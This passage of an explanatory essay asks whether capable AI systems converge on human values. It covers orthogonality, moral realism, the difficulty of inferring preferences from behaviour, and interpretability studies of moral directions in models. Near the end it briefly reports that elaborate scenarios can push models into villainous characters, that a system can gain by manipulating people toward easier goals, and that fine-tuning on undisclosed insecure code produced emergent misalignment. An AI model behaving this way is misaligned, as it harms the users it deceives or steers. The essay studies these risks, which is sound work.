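A defender of orthogonality can point out that people could easily make paperclips if the pay were good enough. In an example from Arbital, aliens offer a million dollars for each one. We would work out how to make as many as possible, and if discoveries in physics changed our idea of what a paperclip was, we would work out what the aliens would accept. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same reasoning. It would also have a motive not to rewrite its goal, since a later version that cared about people instead would make fewer paperclips.

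Taylor answers that the story supports her, because our beliefs about what the aliens wanted would keep changing as we got smarter. That is a fair point against the strong form of orthogonality, but it is much weaker evidence that values converge, because two worshippers of the same river god can both lose their faith and then want entirely different things. Taylor herself says that obliqueness doesn't imply that moral realists are right or that a superintelligence would be good.

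*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) develops the philosopher Nick Land's idea that the drives Bostrom considers mere means tend to become ends in themselves. It argues that when agents compete, those that value intelligence for its own sake should have an advantage over those that must keep checking their plans against an old goal, such as making paperclips. It predicts that the winners will pursue more intelligence, but concedes that they won't necessarily treat people well.

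Nobody has measured how large that advantage would be, and an agent can do a great deal of science to make paperclips without valuing science for its own sake. One commenter points out that ants are enormously successful without being very clever. But the essay shows that the third view need not be reassuring, because the world could push every capable agent toward the same value, and that value could leave no room for humans.

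Selection can also favour gentler values. A comment on another essay, *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, suggests that cooperation might be a convergent value for agents whose whole world is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any single round but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Two traders who meet every week have a similar reason to be honest, since either can take his business elsewhere if he is cheated. If enough of the world works like this, agents could learn to deal fairly without reading any human ethics. They would have less reason to learn to treat fairly those who cannot retaliate, such as cattle.

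### Goodness as a natural cluster

Moral realists make the boldest claim, that some things are good or right whatever anyone thinks of them. The version closest to the natural abstraction hypothesis comes from Richard Boyd's 1988 essay *How to Be a Moral Realist*. Lenman (2013), in *Science, Ethics and Observation*, calls the essay the classic manifesto of a school known as Cornell realism.

Boyd thinks the word "good" works much as "tiger" does. Tigers have striped orange fur and retractable claws, and they eat meat. An animal can lack one of these features and still be a tiger, as a white tiger does, but shared causes keep the features together. People used the word successfully long before they understood those causes, and they have since corrected many mistakes about tigers. The animals guided how people used the word, a relationship that Boyd calls causal regulation.

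In Boyd's account, the cluster behind "good" consists of things that meet important human needs, such as health, friendship and control over one's own life, and that tend to support one another. Someone with friends is more likely to get help when ill, for example, and good health makes friendships easier to keep. If this cluster regulates how people use "good", then goodness is a natural property, and moral progress consists partly in learning more about it.

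The cluster resembles a natural latent. Once you know that people in a village are generally thriving, learning that they have many friends tells you little more about their health. You could also make a fair guess at how well they are doing from their health or their friendships alone. An AI that studied many villages might therefore discover Boyd's cluster without reading any moral opinions. But it would need data about people, because the cluster depends on human needs, and it might treat the result as the same kind of fact as what makes tigers thrive.

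G. E. Moore objected to definitions of this kind in 1903. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* gives the example of defining "good" as "maximally conducive to human welfare". You can still sensibly ask whether something that maximises welfare is good, whereas it would be silly to ask whether a bachelor is unmarried. By Moore's reasoning, "good" therefore doesn't mean the same thing as its proposed definition. Boyd's theory avoids this objection because it doesn't depend on definitions. Water is H₂O, even though people could once sensibly ask whether it was.

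### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons based a new objection on the comparison with water. In a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, a distant planet has lakes and rivers full of a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Its inhabitants call the liquid "water". If a visitor from Earth says "water is H₂O" and a local says "water is XYZ", they aren't disagreeing, because they are talking about different liquids.

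Now imagine a planet where people use "right" and "wrong" much as we do, to decide how to act and to praise or blame one another. On Earth, let's say, the property that regulates "right" has to do with good consequences. On Moral Twin Earth, it has to do with keeping to certain duties. A man has promised his dying friend to spend the friend's savings on a statue of his dog, but the money would do more good at a clinic. We say it would be right to give it to the clinic, and they say it wouldn't. The argument against Boyd then runs:

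1. A moral word refers to whichever natural property regulates its use.
2. Different properties regulate "right" on the two planets.
3. So the word refers to different things on the two planets.
4. So we and the people of Moral Twin Earth don't disagree about the statue.
5. But we plainly do disagree, so (1) is false.

If (1) were true, both sides could be correct, just as an American who says a man is wearing only pants and an Englishman who denies it could both be correct, because "pants" means trousers in American English and underwear in British English. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* describes the thought experiment as a revival of Moore's argument.

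Realists have several replies. Väyrynen (2018), in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, argues that the objection misreads Boyd, whose theory includes a condition about speakers' knowledge as well as a causal link. *Good on Twin Earth* instead revises the theory. We don't defer to any science about what is good in the way we defer to chemists about what water is. We change our minds about what is good when our moral theory changes, so on this account moral words pick out categories that matter morally, even if those categories aren't useful for explaining things. If so, a model could learn everything that helps it predict the world and still lack the moral theory it needs to identify what is good.

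The reply most relevant to natural abstractions is the philosopher David Lewis's idea of reference magnetism. A word tends to refer to the most natural category that roughly fits its use, as if that category attracted it. Everything people have ever said about cats also fits a gerrymandered category that contains every cat born so far and, from 2050 onwards, every fox. "Cat" still means cat because cats are the more natural category. If one moral property is far more natural than its rivals, "right" could refer to it on both planets. We and the people of Moral Twin Earth would then be talking about the same thing, and at least one side would be mistaken about the statue.

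This would make the meaning of moral words depend partly on the world, but it assumes that such a property exists. Good consequences and faithfulness to duty may be about equally natural, in which case naturalness would not make both words refer to the same one. And a category that is natural because it simplifies physics or prediction need not be the one people should live by. *Normative Reference Magnets* (Williams, 2018) gives a different explanation of why "wrong" keeps its reference, based on a theory of how to interpret what people think and on assumptions about what is right and wrong. That may be a good explanation of the word, but it gives no independent support for those assumptions to someone who doubts them.

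A language model that had read the libraries of both planets could represent both patterns and predict what either side would say about the statue, without needing to know whether "right" had one meaning or two. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) raises the question of how a visitor who knew both what was right and what was right in the other planet's sense would decide which to consult when she acted. Learning more about either standard wouldn't by itself settle that question.

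### Would ideal reasoners agree?

Realists could instead look to what thinkers would conclude under better conditions. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories lead to the same principles. He also hoped for wider agreement, and thought that people would have very similar beliefs about what matters if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences. If this were true of every capable mind, AI models could be expected to agree too once they had thought hard enough.

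Sharon Street's 2006 paper *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* gives a reason to doubt that human agreement is evidence of moral truth. Evolution has strongly influenced what people value. Parents who cared about their children had more descendants than parents who didn't, so most of us now think we have good reason to look after our children. Street asks how this influence relates to the moral facts that realists believe in.

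If the evolutionary pressures on our values have no relation to moral truth, it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had led us to it. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. If there is a relation, the realist has to say that our ancestors survived partly because they could detect moral truths. That is a scientific claim, and Street thinks there is a simpler and better explanation, which is that some values helped our ancestors survive whether or not they were true. For example, caring for children helps them survive whether or not it is a moral truth that one should.

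Joe Carlsmith, who has often written against realism, also considers our lack of access to moral facts the strongest objection to it. But he points out that our knowledge of mathematics raises similar puzzles, and few people give up arithmetic because of them. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, think anyone who wants to align AI must address arguments like Street's, whatever their moral theory. If evolution gave us some values that don't deserve our confidence, a model that learned its values from us could inherit them.

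AI could in principle provide evidence for this view that humans cannot provide themselves. If a mind with a completely different origin and no access to human opinions concluded that cruelty is wrong, its agreement with us would be hard to explain by human evolution. Today's language models are poor candidates because they learned from the writing of humans, whose judgement is in question.

Street is also sceptical that ideal reasoners would agree. In a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, she discusses a character Parfit invented as a clear case of irrationality. The man cares about his future pain like anyone else, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Street argues that if you imagine him in enough detail, with no factual errors and no contradictions among his attitudes, he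 begins to seem more strange than mistaken. She calls such people ideally coherent eccentrics.

There is some reason to think that capable models would rarely turn out like him, just as they would rarely prefer parks on Tuesdays and car parks on every other day. But this would only make him unusual, and the same reasoning doesn't apply to another of Street's eccentrics, a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants other people to suffer. His preferences could be a kind person's with the sign reversed, and shared representations don't rule that out.

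Parfit could reply that anyone who sees no reason to avoid agony must be under some distorting influence. But "distorting influence" could then come to mean whatever stops people from agreeing with Parfit. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) describes the difficulty as a choice between two accounts of ideal reasoning. If ideal reasoning requires only knowledge and consistency, many moral outlooks will survive it, and the one an agent reaches will depend on where it started. If it also requires responding to the right reasons, ideal reasoners may well agree, but we would already need to know which reasons were right.

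### What a moral truth would have to do

Even if realism is true and every capable mind can discover that cruelty is wrong, that discovery wouldn't stop a mind that didn't care. Carlsmith describes a strong form of realism as one with a vision of the good that "all true-seeing minds would recognize and respond to". But a mind could recognise the good without responding to it, as people do when they sincerely agree that they ought to visit their mothers and then don't go.

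To get from moral truth to shared values, the realist therefore also needs the premise that knowledge of what is right must motivate any being that has it. Arbital calls this universalist moral internalism. It is a stronger claim than the more familiar idea that people who sincerely call something right are at least somewhat inclined to do it. The familiar idea could be a fact about people, or about how we use the word "right", and it might not apply to a mind built differently.

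A defender of the premise can say that a paperclip maximiser is irrational, or that it doesn't really understand what "right" means, however well it predicts our moral judgements. The reply on Arbital, much like the one Bostrom would give, is that the agent would be just as powerful anyway. For the defender's argument to matter for AI, it would have to show that indifference to morality makes an agent worse at achieving its goals.

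Many realists deny that recognising a reason must motivate a person to act on it. Parfit insisted on distinguishing between having a reason and being moved by it. He thought a person could have a decisive reason to see a doctor, and even know it, without being moved to go. He hoped for agreement in beliefs about what matters, so even if every capable AI eventually shared those beliefs, some might still pursue other goals, such as making paperclips.

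## Whether human values can be recovered from what people say and do

According to steps (2) and (3) of the extension argument, human evaluations are part of what models' data are about, so capable models converge in how they represent those evaluations. "Evaluations" here can mean judgements or the goals that guide people's actions. People write down many of their judgements, for example that a colleague behaved badly, but a learner usually has to infer people's goals from what they do. Even a learner that could predict everything a person would ever do might be unable to work out what the person wanted.

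### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and train a system to collect as much reward as it can. This works badly when nobody can write the reward function down. For example, a good taxi driver balances speed, comfort and the risk of scraping the car, but she probably couldn't say how many seconds of delay a smoother ride is worth.

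Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses the driver's behaviour to infer which reward function she was pursuing. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for this in 2000. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain that these algorithms look for the reward function under which the observed behaviour outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. A system that correctly inferred the driver's goal could drive better than she does, which it could not do by only copying her.

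A person's policy, π, is the full list of what she would do in every situation. Many reward functions fit the same policy. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding 5 to each leaves the same actions best. More observation removes some of it. A driver who always takes the coast road may like the sea or want the shortest route, and you could find out which by watching her in a town where the coast road is longer.

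But that only works if the driver reliably picks the best route for her purposes. Real drivers get lost, misjudge the traffic and take the motorway out of habit. A learner that doesn't know what kinds of mistakes drivers make also can't be sure whether a given choice reflects a preference or a mistake, and more observation may not resolve this.

### The cake example

To allow for mistakes, Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as two parts. The reward function *R* represents what she wants. The planner *p* turns what she wants into what she does, and it includes her good sense as well as her forgetfulness and biases. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits her behaviour π if *p*(*R*) = π.

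Suppose that Nadia's office puts out cake and fruit every afternoon, and she always takes the cake. At least three pairs fit:

| | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher reward |
| Self-defeating cake-hater | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower reward |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Picks cake whatever the rewards |

Charging Nadia for cake wouldn't show whether she loves it, hates it or eats it out of habit. Suppose she will pay £3 for a slice but not £4. If she loves cake, she values a slice at somewhere between the two. If she dislikes cake by the same amount, enjoys losing money and always picks the option she likes less, she stops paying at the same price. She could also just have a habit of paying £3 and refusing at £4. The cake-hating explanation reverses the sign of both her reward function and her planner, the process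 that turns rewards into choices, and the two reversals cancel in every experiment you could run.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a more general result. For every policy π and every reward function *R*, some planner *p* satisfies *p*(*R*) = π. The proof is to choose a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. So Nadia's behaviour is compatible with any goal.

This matters to anyone who wants help from an AI system. Suppose a system can bring a user either cake or fruit, and rewards run from −1 to 1. If it brings cake when she hates cake and loves fruit, she gets −1 when she could have had 1, a loss of 2. Bringing fruit risks the same loss if her tastes are the reverse. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1 whichever she prefers, and no other strategy can guarantee a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a more general theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues,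 which shows that whatever the system does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

People usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring simpler explanations, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. They then argue as follows:

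1. Take any pair (*p*, *R*) that fits Nadia, including the one most people would call correct. One short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns a program for the pair into a program for her policy.
2. Another short instruction turns a program for her policy into a program for a degenerate pair, one that fits for trivial reasons. An example is "give 1 for whatever Nadia does and 0 for anything else, then pick the action with the highest reward".
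3. So a degenerate pair is never much more complex than any other pair that fits.

If *c* is the length of the added instructions, this gives

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(*p*, *R*) + *c*

The degenerate pair in step 2 extends the rational cake-lover explanation to everything else Nadia does. It implies that if she missed her train this morning, she wanted to miss it. The cake-hater and the creature of habit have programs of about the same length. Similarly, the correct pair and its opposite, (−*p*, −*R*), differ in length by little more than two minus signs.

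The result depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the program for the correct pair is one character long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by assuming a "reasonable" language, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

A more serious limit is that the inequality shows only that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, not that the correct pair is more complex. If the correct pair were 100 bits shorter than the degenerate ones, a learner that halved a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit would strongly prefer it. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also argue, without a proof, that the correct pair's complexity is well above the minimum. Their main reason is that the correct pair, unlike the degenerate ones, has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's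 social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A correct account would treat this effect as a mistake, but not people's willingness to pay more for better chocolate.

This is good evidence that the correct pair is complicated. It is weaker evidence that the pair is more complicated than the behaviour, because the shortest description of what people do might be one of their actual desires and failings. But it might instead be a description of brain cells, without reference to desires.

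The problem of the exact opposite doesn't depend on that question. Being simpler by two minus signs is a small advantage, and it could reverse if the explanations were written in another language. Adding two cancelling minus signs to a theory in physics wouldn't change its forecasts, so it wouldn't matter which version you used. With Nadia it would matter a great deal, because a system that pursued −*R* would give her the opposite of what she wanted.

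Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of Hume's gap, with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". But what Nadia wants is a fact about her, so the result is closer to underdetermination, like the ambiguity that Spizzirri found in people's recorded choices. Underdetermination still resembles Hume's gap in that a learner facing either problem can know everything that will happen and not have its answer.

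### Looking at how someone decides

Perhaps the learner should look at how Nadia reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this idea using a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. Her action is the same either way, but a record of her thinking would show whether she reasoned from the cards or from Bob's manner.

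To read such a record, you would need to know which brain states stand for the cards and which for Bob. Fodor raised the same problem about the state that occurs for both dogs and horses in poor light. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes a machine whose whole program we know, though we still can't say what it wants. It presses one button repeatedly until somebody presses a switch, and then it presses a second button instead. The switch may be forcing the machine to abandon the first button, which it likes, freeing it to press the second, which it preferred all along, or changing what it likes.

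Similar questions arise about people, even if a machine this simple arguably doesn't want anything. If a woman buys a perfume after seeing a manipulative advertisement, a system that assumes she is rational will conclude that she wants the perfume, while one that assumes the advertisement overrode her judgement will conclude that her wants haven't changed. Assuming rationality is dangerous in a system that can influence people. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system unsure of a person's goals can expect a higher score if it pushes them to act as if they had a goal that is easier to satisfy, even one it thinks they are unlikely to have.

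### What each added assumption brings with it

Inverse reinforcement learning can still be useful, but a learner needs some assumption about how people's wants lead to their actions, and each of the usual assumptions has a drawback.

When economists treat purchases as revealed preferences, they assume that people choose what they want. This rules out the possibility that someone eats cake despite hating it, or only out of habit. But it also rules out mistakes, so someone who fails an exam would count as having wanted to fail.

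**People choose what they want, with random errors.** This is called noisy rationality. The usual version makes the probability of an action proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value, so that

P(cake) / P(fruit) = *e*^(*R*(cake) − *R*(fruit))

If Nadia takes cake three days in four, the ratio of days she takes it to days she doesn't is 3, and the learner infers that she values cake more by ln 3, or about 1.10. If she takes it 39 days in 40, the difference rises to ln 39, or about 3.66. This assumes that errors are random and become rarer as more is at stake. But if Nadia is on a diet and her resolve fails at about four o'clock, her errors aren't random, and the learner's estimate of how much she values cake will rise the more reliably her resolve fails.

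**People have particular biases.** Owain Evans and colleagues built some common ones into the model and inferred people's preferences and biases together. One of these is hyperbolic discounting, a form of impatience that is strongest over short delays. Suppose the present value of a reward is reward / (1 + delay in days). Cake gives Nadia a reward of 5 at once, while fruit gives her 8 the next morning, when she feels better for having eaten it. If she chooses on the spot, cake is worth 5 and fruit 8/2 = 4, so she takes the cake. If she had to order ten days ahead, cake would be worth 5/11, or about 0.45, and fruit 8/12, or about 0.67, so she would order fruit. A learner with this model can explain both choices and infer that fruit is better for her by her own standards.

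The same choices have another explanation. Nadia may prefer cake and order fruit in advance only because her colleagues can see the order form. In that case her bias is conformity, and her choice of cake at the table is the one to respect. A modeller who lists impatience as a bias but leaves out conformity has already favoured the explanation that she prefers fruit.

Some researchers propose treating people's apparent mistakes as sensible shortcuts that made good use of limited brains in the conditions in which our ancestors lived. An AI learning human values would then have a principled account of how people turn goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumes people's goals roughly match what evolution selected for, which they certainly don't, as the use of contraception shows.

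What people say they want is probably the most useful evidence of their values available, but a learner needs assumptions to interpret it. If Nadia eats cake and says, "I wish I hadn't eaten that", the obvious conclusion is that eating it was a mistake. However, speech is also behavior, so her statement is part of her policy. That policy fits a planner that makes a cake-lover complain about cake as well as it fits one that makes a dieter admit a mistake. To use her statement, the learner has to assume that she is sincere and knows her own mind, and it has to decide which statement counts if she later says something different. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and that they overlook some of their own biases.

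A learner that relies on text also gets an uneven sample of what people say to one another. Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026), in *The Deontic Gap*, found that AI-generated text uses "should", "have to" and "had to" less often than present-day human writing. Its overall rate of such words is in the range of formal published English, and they think this reflects the models' training data. A sentence like "You have to ring your mother" is more likely to come up in conversation than in a book. They counted the words models choose, though, and a model may represent obligations that it rarely expresses in this way.

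Armstrong debated with a commenter on his essay about how many assumptions a learner needs. The commenter had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and he thought this one choice was enough to reject the most dangerous reward functions. He expected a modest number of such examples to remove most of the harmful ones. Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but said that a great many would remain, and that choosing enough examples to exclude them all amounts to writing the right one by hand. Both points seem right. A system could infer that people don't want to be stabbed from almost any sensible assumption, but far fewer assumptions would let it work out how much a man of sixty would give up now for a more comfortable old age.

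### Moral directions in language models

A language model's training data include people's verdicts on each other as well as their choices, and researchers can look inside the model for a representation of those verdicts. A common method is to run the model on many sentences about, say, cruelty, average the activation vectors, and subtract the average for a set of contrast sentences. The result is a direction, and a new sentence's score is how far its activation vector extends along it.

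Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the five concerns into which moral foundations theory divides morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They studied seven base models and their post-trained versions from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They built the directions from about 200 scenarios per concern, then tested them on Reddit posts that people had labelled.

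All five directions picked up the labelled concern in all seven base models, so post-training wasn't needed to create them. The separation was modest, with the scores of labelled and comparison posts differing by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, depending on the model and the concern. To count as picking up a concern, a direction only had to rank a labelled post above a comparison post more than 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. These figures also come from whichever layer gave the best separation, which biases them upward.

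Post-training changed the directions differently across model families. At the layers that had worked best in the base models, it strengthened care in the smaller Llama model by 0.35 and sanctity in Mistral by 0.25, but it weakened all five directions in the smallest Qwen model. Yu and colleagues also added the directions to the models' activations while the models answered a moral questionnaire. The answers shifted steadily as expected in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, so the models use something along these directions when they rate moral statements.

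*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, the study of OLMo models from the first section, adds liberty to the list and examines how the six concerns relate to each other. It used linear probes, which are simple classifiers, trained to tell moral sentences from neutral ones on the same topics, with 32 pairs per concern. The probes didn't show the grouping that moral foundations theory predicts, with care, fairness and liberty in one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity in the other. In the smallest model, care was most often grouped with sanctity, perhaps because both concern protecting something vulnerable. But there are only ten ways to divide six concerns into two groups of three, so the test could not have reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

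A second result casts doubt on the hope that these concerns are natural abstractions. When an algorithm sorted the activations for moral sentences without any information about the six concerns, the groups it found had almost nothing to do with them. The best match scored 0.032, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The model contains enough information to tell loyalty from fairness, but the researcher had to start with a list of concerns to find the distinction.

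The probes may also be partly detecting emotion, which could explain some of the similarity between the six directions. Sentences about cruelty and betrayal are upsetting as well as morally relevant, and the study had no comparison set of sentences that were emotional but not moral.

### When moral value distorts other judgements

People can recognize that a sentence is grammatical even when it describes a terrible crime. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models also distinguish between different kinds of good. They wrote 68 sentences in which moral value and grammar varied independently, so a sentence about donating a kidney might be written in perfect English or in very bad English. People and models rated each sentence separately for morality and grammar.

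The correlation between the two ratings was only 0.05 for people, but 0.58 for GPT-3.5, 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.33 for Gemma-2 9B. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about someone abandoning their children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about someone spending their retirement savings on clean water for villages.

Price ratings had the same problem. Cho and colleagues placed an object of known price in the background of each scene, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist during a kidney donation. When Qwen rated the objects alone, its price ratings correlated with actual prices at 0.78. In the moral scenes, they correlated with actual prices at only 0.24 and with people's moral ratings at 0.73. The influence ran in one direction, since the models' moral ratings stayed accurate whatever the grammar or price.

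They then reversed the component of each of Qwen's activations along its moral direction. The correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, and its grammar ratings improved too. This is good evidence that moral information was interfering with the other judgements. The base models' activations also showed the overlap, which suggests that it begins in pretraining. Cho and colleagues suspect that the overlap arises partly because people use the word "good" for deeds, sentences and bargains.

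However, the ratings of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept morality and grammar about as separate as people's ratings did. Newer models have since replaced all three, and the problem may disappear as models become more capable. But the weaker models show that a system can closely match human moral verdicts and still be wrong about what counts as a moral question.

### Whether the models found the same thing

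Finding a moral direction in each of several models is weaker evidence for step (3) than finding that the models represent morality alike, because models that each have such a direction can still differ in what they represent as moral.

Yu and colleagues studied models that different companies had trained separately, which is the right kind of sample. But they built the directions separately in each model and compared how well they worked, without testing whether the directions arranged the same sentences in the same way across models. They did find that the models represent moral concerns in different layers. The features most closely aligned with those concerns were concentrated in the middle layers of the Llama models and nearer the beginning or end of the Qwen models.

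The distances between moral directions are very similar across the three OLMo models. But the models all come from Ai2, split text into words and word fragments in the same way, and learned from similar data, so this is weak evidence about models with separate origins. Even within one model, the direction depends on the sentences used to find it. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the author built a second set of directions from scenarios written by psychologists. The cosine between the two care directions was 0.19, and between the two authority directions it was 0.07. Both are higher than chance would give, but far too low to show that the two methods found a single "care direction".

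A better test would apply the measures from the research on representational convergence to moral sentences, and ask whether two separately trained models agree on which wrongs are most alike. None of the three studies does this. The closest evidence comes from the ratings that Cho and colleagues collected. The moral ratings of GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5 7B each correlated with the human averages at 0.97. Two sets of ratings that both match a third so closely must also match each other, with a correlation of at least

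0.97² − (1 − 0.97²) ≈ 0.88

Two models from different companies, one American and one Chinese, gave the sentences nearly the same moral ratings. But the sentences included many easy cases, such as donating a kidney and selling fake cancer medicine to desperate patients. Both models had also learned from human writing and been through post-training. The result fits the earlier finding that models agree on coarse similarities, but it doesn't show whether they would agree on cases that divide people.

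### Judgements and the goals behind them

Each of these studies measured success against human labels or ratings. The models have therefore recovered a pattern in people's judgements, which Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not rule out. If a model predicts that readers will approve of a theft and they condemn it, their responses reveal the error, and training can correct it. But a wrong guess about Nadia's goals never has to produce a wrong prediction, because some planner can always be combined with those goals to predict the same behaviour.

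Text does contain a lot about goals, though, because people constantly explain one another's behaviour. Nadia's sister may write that Nadia eats cake when she is stressed, while a friend may write that Nadia has earned it. Armstrong and Mindermann think people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, because they often agree about what others want. By learning to predict these explanations, a language model can pick up a description of those assumptions without anyone writing them out. This may be the most practical way to supply the assumptions that inverse reinforcement learning lacks.

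A developer who used the model in this way would be assuming that people's ordinary explanations are correct, at least when they agree. These explanations often conflict. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A model trained on writing from both countries could learn both kinds of explanation and predict which one a given reader would find natural, without any evidence about which was true of the person being described.

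Step (2) is therefore sound for people's judgements, but it holds for their goals only in the sense that the data contain people's accounts of those goals. The support for step (3) is limited in the same way. Separately trained models seem to converge on the clearest moral verdicts, but nobody has shown that they converge on the goals of the people who gave those verdicts.

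## Whether a model that represents a value comes to act on it

Even if capable models represent human judgements in much the same way, as they seem to for easy cases, they will share values only if a model that represents an evaluation also comes to hold it, which is step (4) of the extension argument. Experiments since 2025 suggest that a model's representation of good and bad influences its behaviour, but that a small amount of training can determine whether it favours good or bad.

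### Knowing and caring

People who doubt step (4) often use the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care", from a 2013 essay by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that warns about advanced AI. Bensinger was answering people who thought a superintelligent machine would be safe because it would understand what we meant. He replied that programmers have to write the machine's goal at the start, before it understands very much, and that this goal will still guide the machine after it understands human values better than they do. The programmers could add an instruction to adopt human values once the machine understands them, but they would have to code that instruction too, and could get it wrong in the same way.

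Ten years later, Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that language models should have made MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He divides the problem into specifying a function that scores outcomes about as well as an average person would and getting an AI to pursue high scores. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares had illustrated the difficulty of specification with the example of Mickey Mouse, who tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flooded room because his instruction left out everything else he wanted. GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model when Barnett wrote, could identify the flood as a bad outcome. He suggested that developers could soon use a model's answers as the scoring function.

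Barnett argued that GPT-4 answered when asked what people valued, whereas a machine that knew this might lie about it or say nothing. He stressed that he was neither claiming GPT-4 cared about human values nor accusing MIRI of having expected AI to misunderstand people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thought it was far easier to get something into an AI's predictions than into its preferences, and that the complexity of human values matters because it makes the preferences harder to get exactly right. Bensinger added that MIRI had never thought a function like Barnett's would solve much of the problem. Soares thought it was easy to know what to do when a woman is in labour and your car has a flat tyre, but hard to pick out a goal that would still be good if a very powerful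 system pursued it. He thought ordinary people couldn't do that directly either.

Another critic pointed out that a short program could also dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answered what was good, yet nobody thinks the telephone solved part of the alignment problem. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a source of moral verdicts is enough. But a language model can judge a million outputs during training, which a stranger on the telephone can't do. Constitutional AI already uses a model in this way, to criticise answers using written principles. Barnett was therefore right that language models make one part of the work easier, but that part is step (3).

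A year later, Barnett restated his case in terms of behaviour. He wrote that language models usually do what their users mean and don't push a literal reading of an instruction to extremes. This version is closer to step (4). If holding a value means having an evaluative disposition, then GPT-4 held some values. A sceptic can say that GPT-4 was only predicting what a helpful assistant would write, but would then have to explain what evidence could distinguish predicting from preferring in such a system. In 2023 nobody knew enough about GPT-4's inner workings to say.

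It may be more useful to ask under what conditions a model keeps acting on a value. A model that helps people in ordinary conversations might stop helping them when a user gives it an unusual prompt, when it faces a situation unlike any in its training, or when it has the power to pursue an outcome for weeks. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that a chat assistant is kind in ordinary conversations and still expect its kindness to fail once it has that power.

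### Many characters in one model

A base model has no single disposition to test, because the text it learned to continue came from millions of people who wanted different things. To predict the next words of a story, it has to take into account who might be speaking. In symbols, with *c* standing for a possible character, a good predictor behaves roughly as if it calculated

P(next words | text) = Σ P(*c* | text) P(next words | text, *c*)

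where the sum runs over all the characters who might be speaking.

Suppose the narrator of a story has just found a wallet. From the text so far, the model assigns a 90% chance that he is honest and a 10% chance that he is a crook. An honest narrator would hand the wallet in 80% of the time, and a crook 10% of the time. The model should then assign a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73 that he hands it in. If the story had opened with him boasting about a burglary, and this raised the chance that he is a crook to 70%, the probability would fall to 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

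The model has the same information about honesty in both cases. The opening of the story changes only which character's values shape the continuation. This shows, as the example of Linda and David did in the first section, that step (4) can't be true of a base model. It could be true of a character that the model continues in nearly every context, and post-training is supposed to produce such a character.

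According to Marks and colleagues, the other characters remain in the model after post-training. This would help explain why an elaborate scenario can sometimes get a well-behaved model to write like a villain. It also suggests that training could make the model act as a different character, even if the trainers meant to change only a narrow habit.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case of this comes from Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), whose paper *Emergent Misalignment* later appeared in revised form in *Nature*. They trained GPT-4o, which had already been through post-training, on 6,000 coding examples. In each one, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole and didn't mention it. None of the examples discussed ethics, politics or AI.

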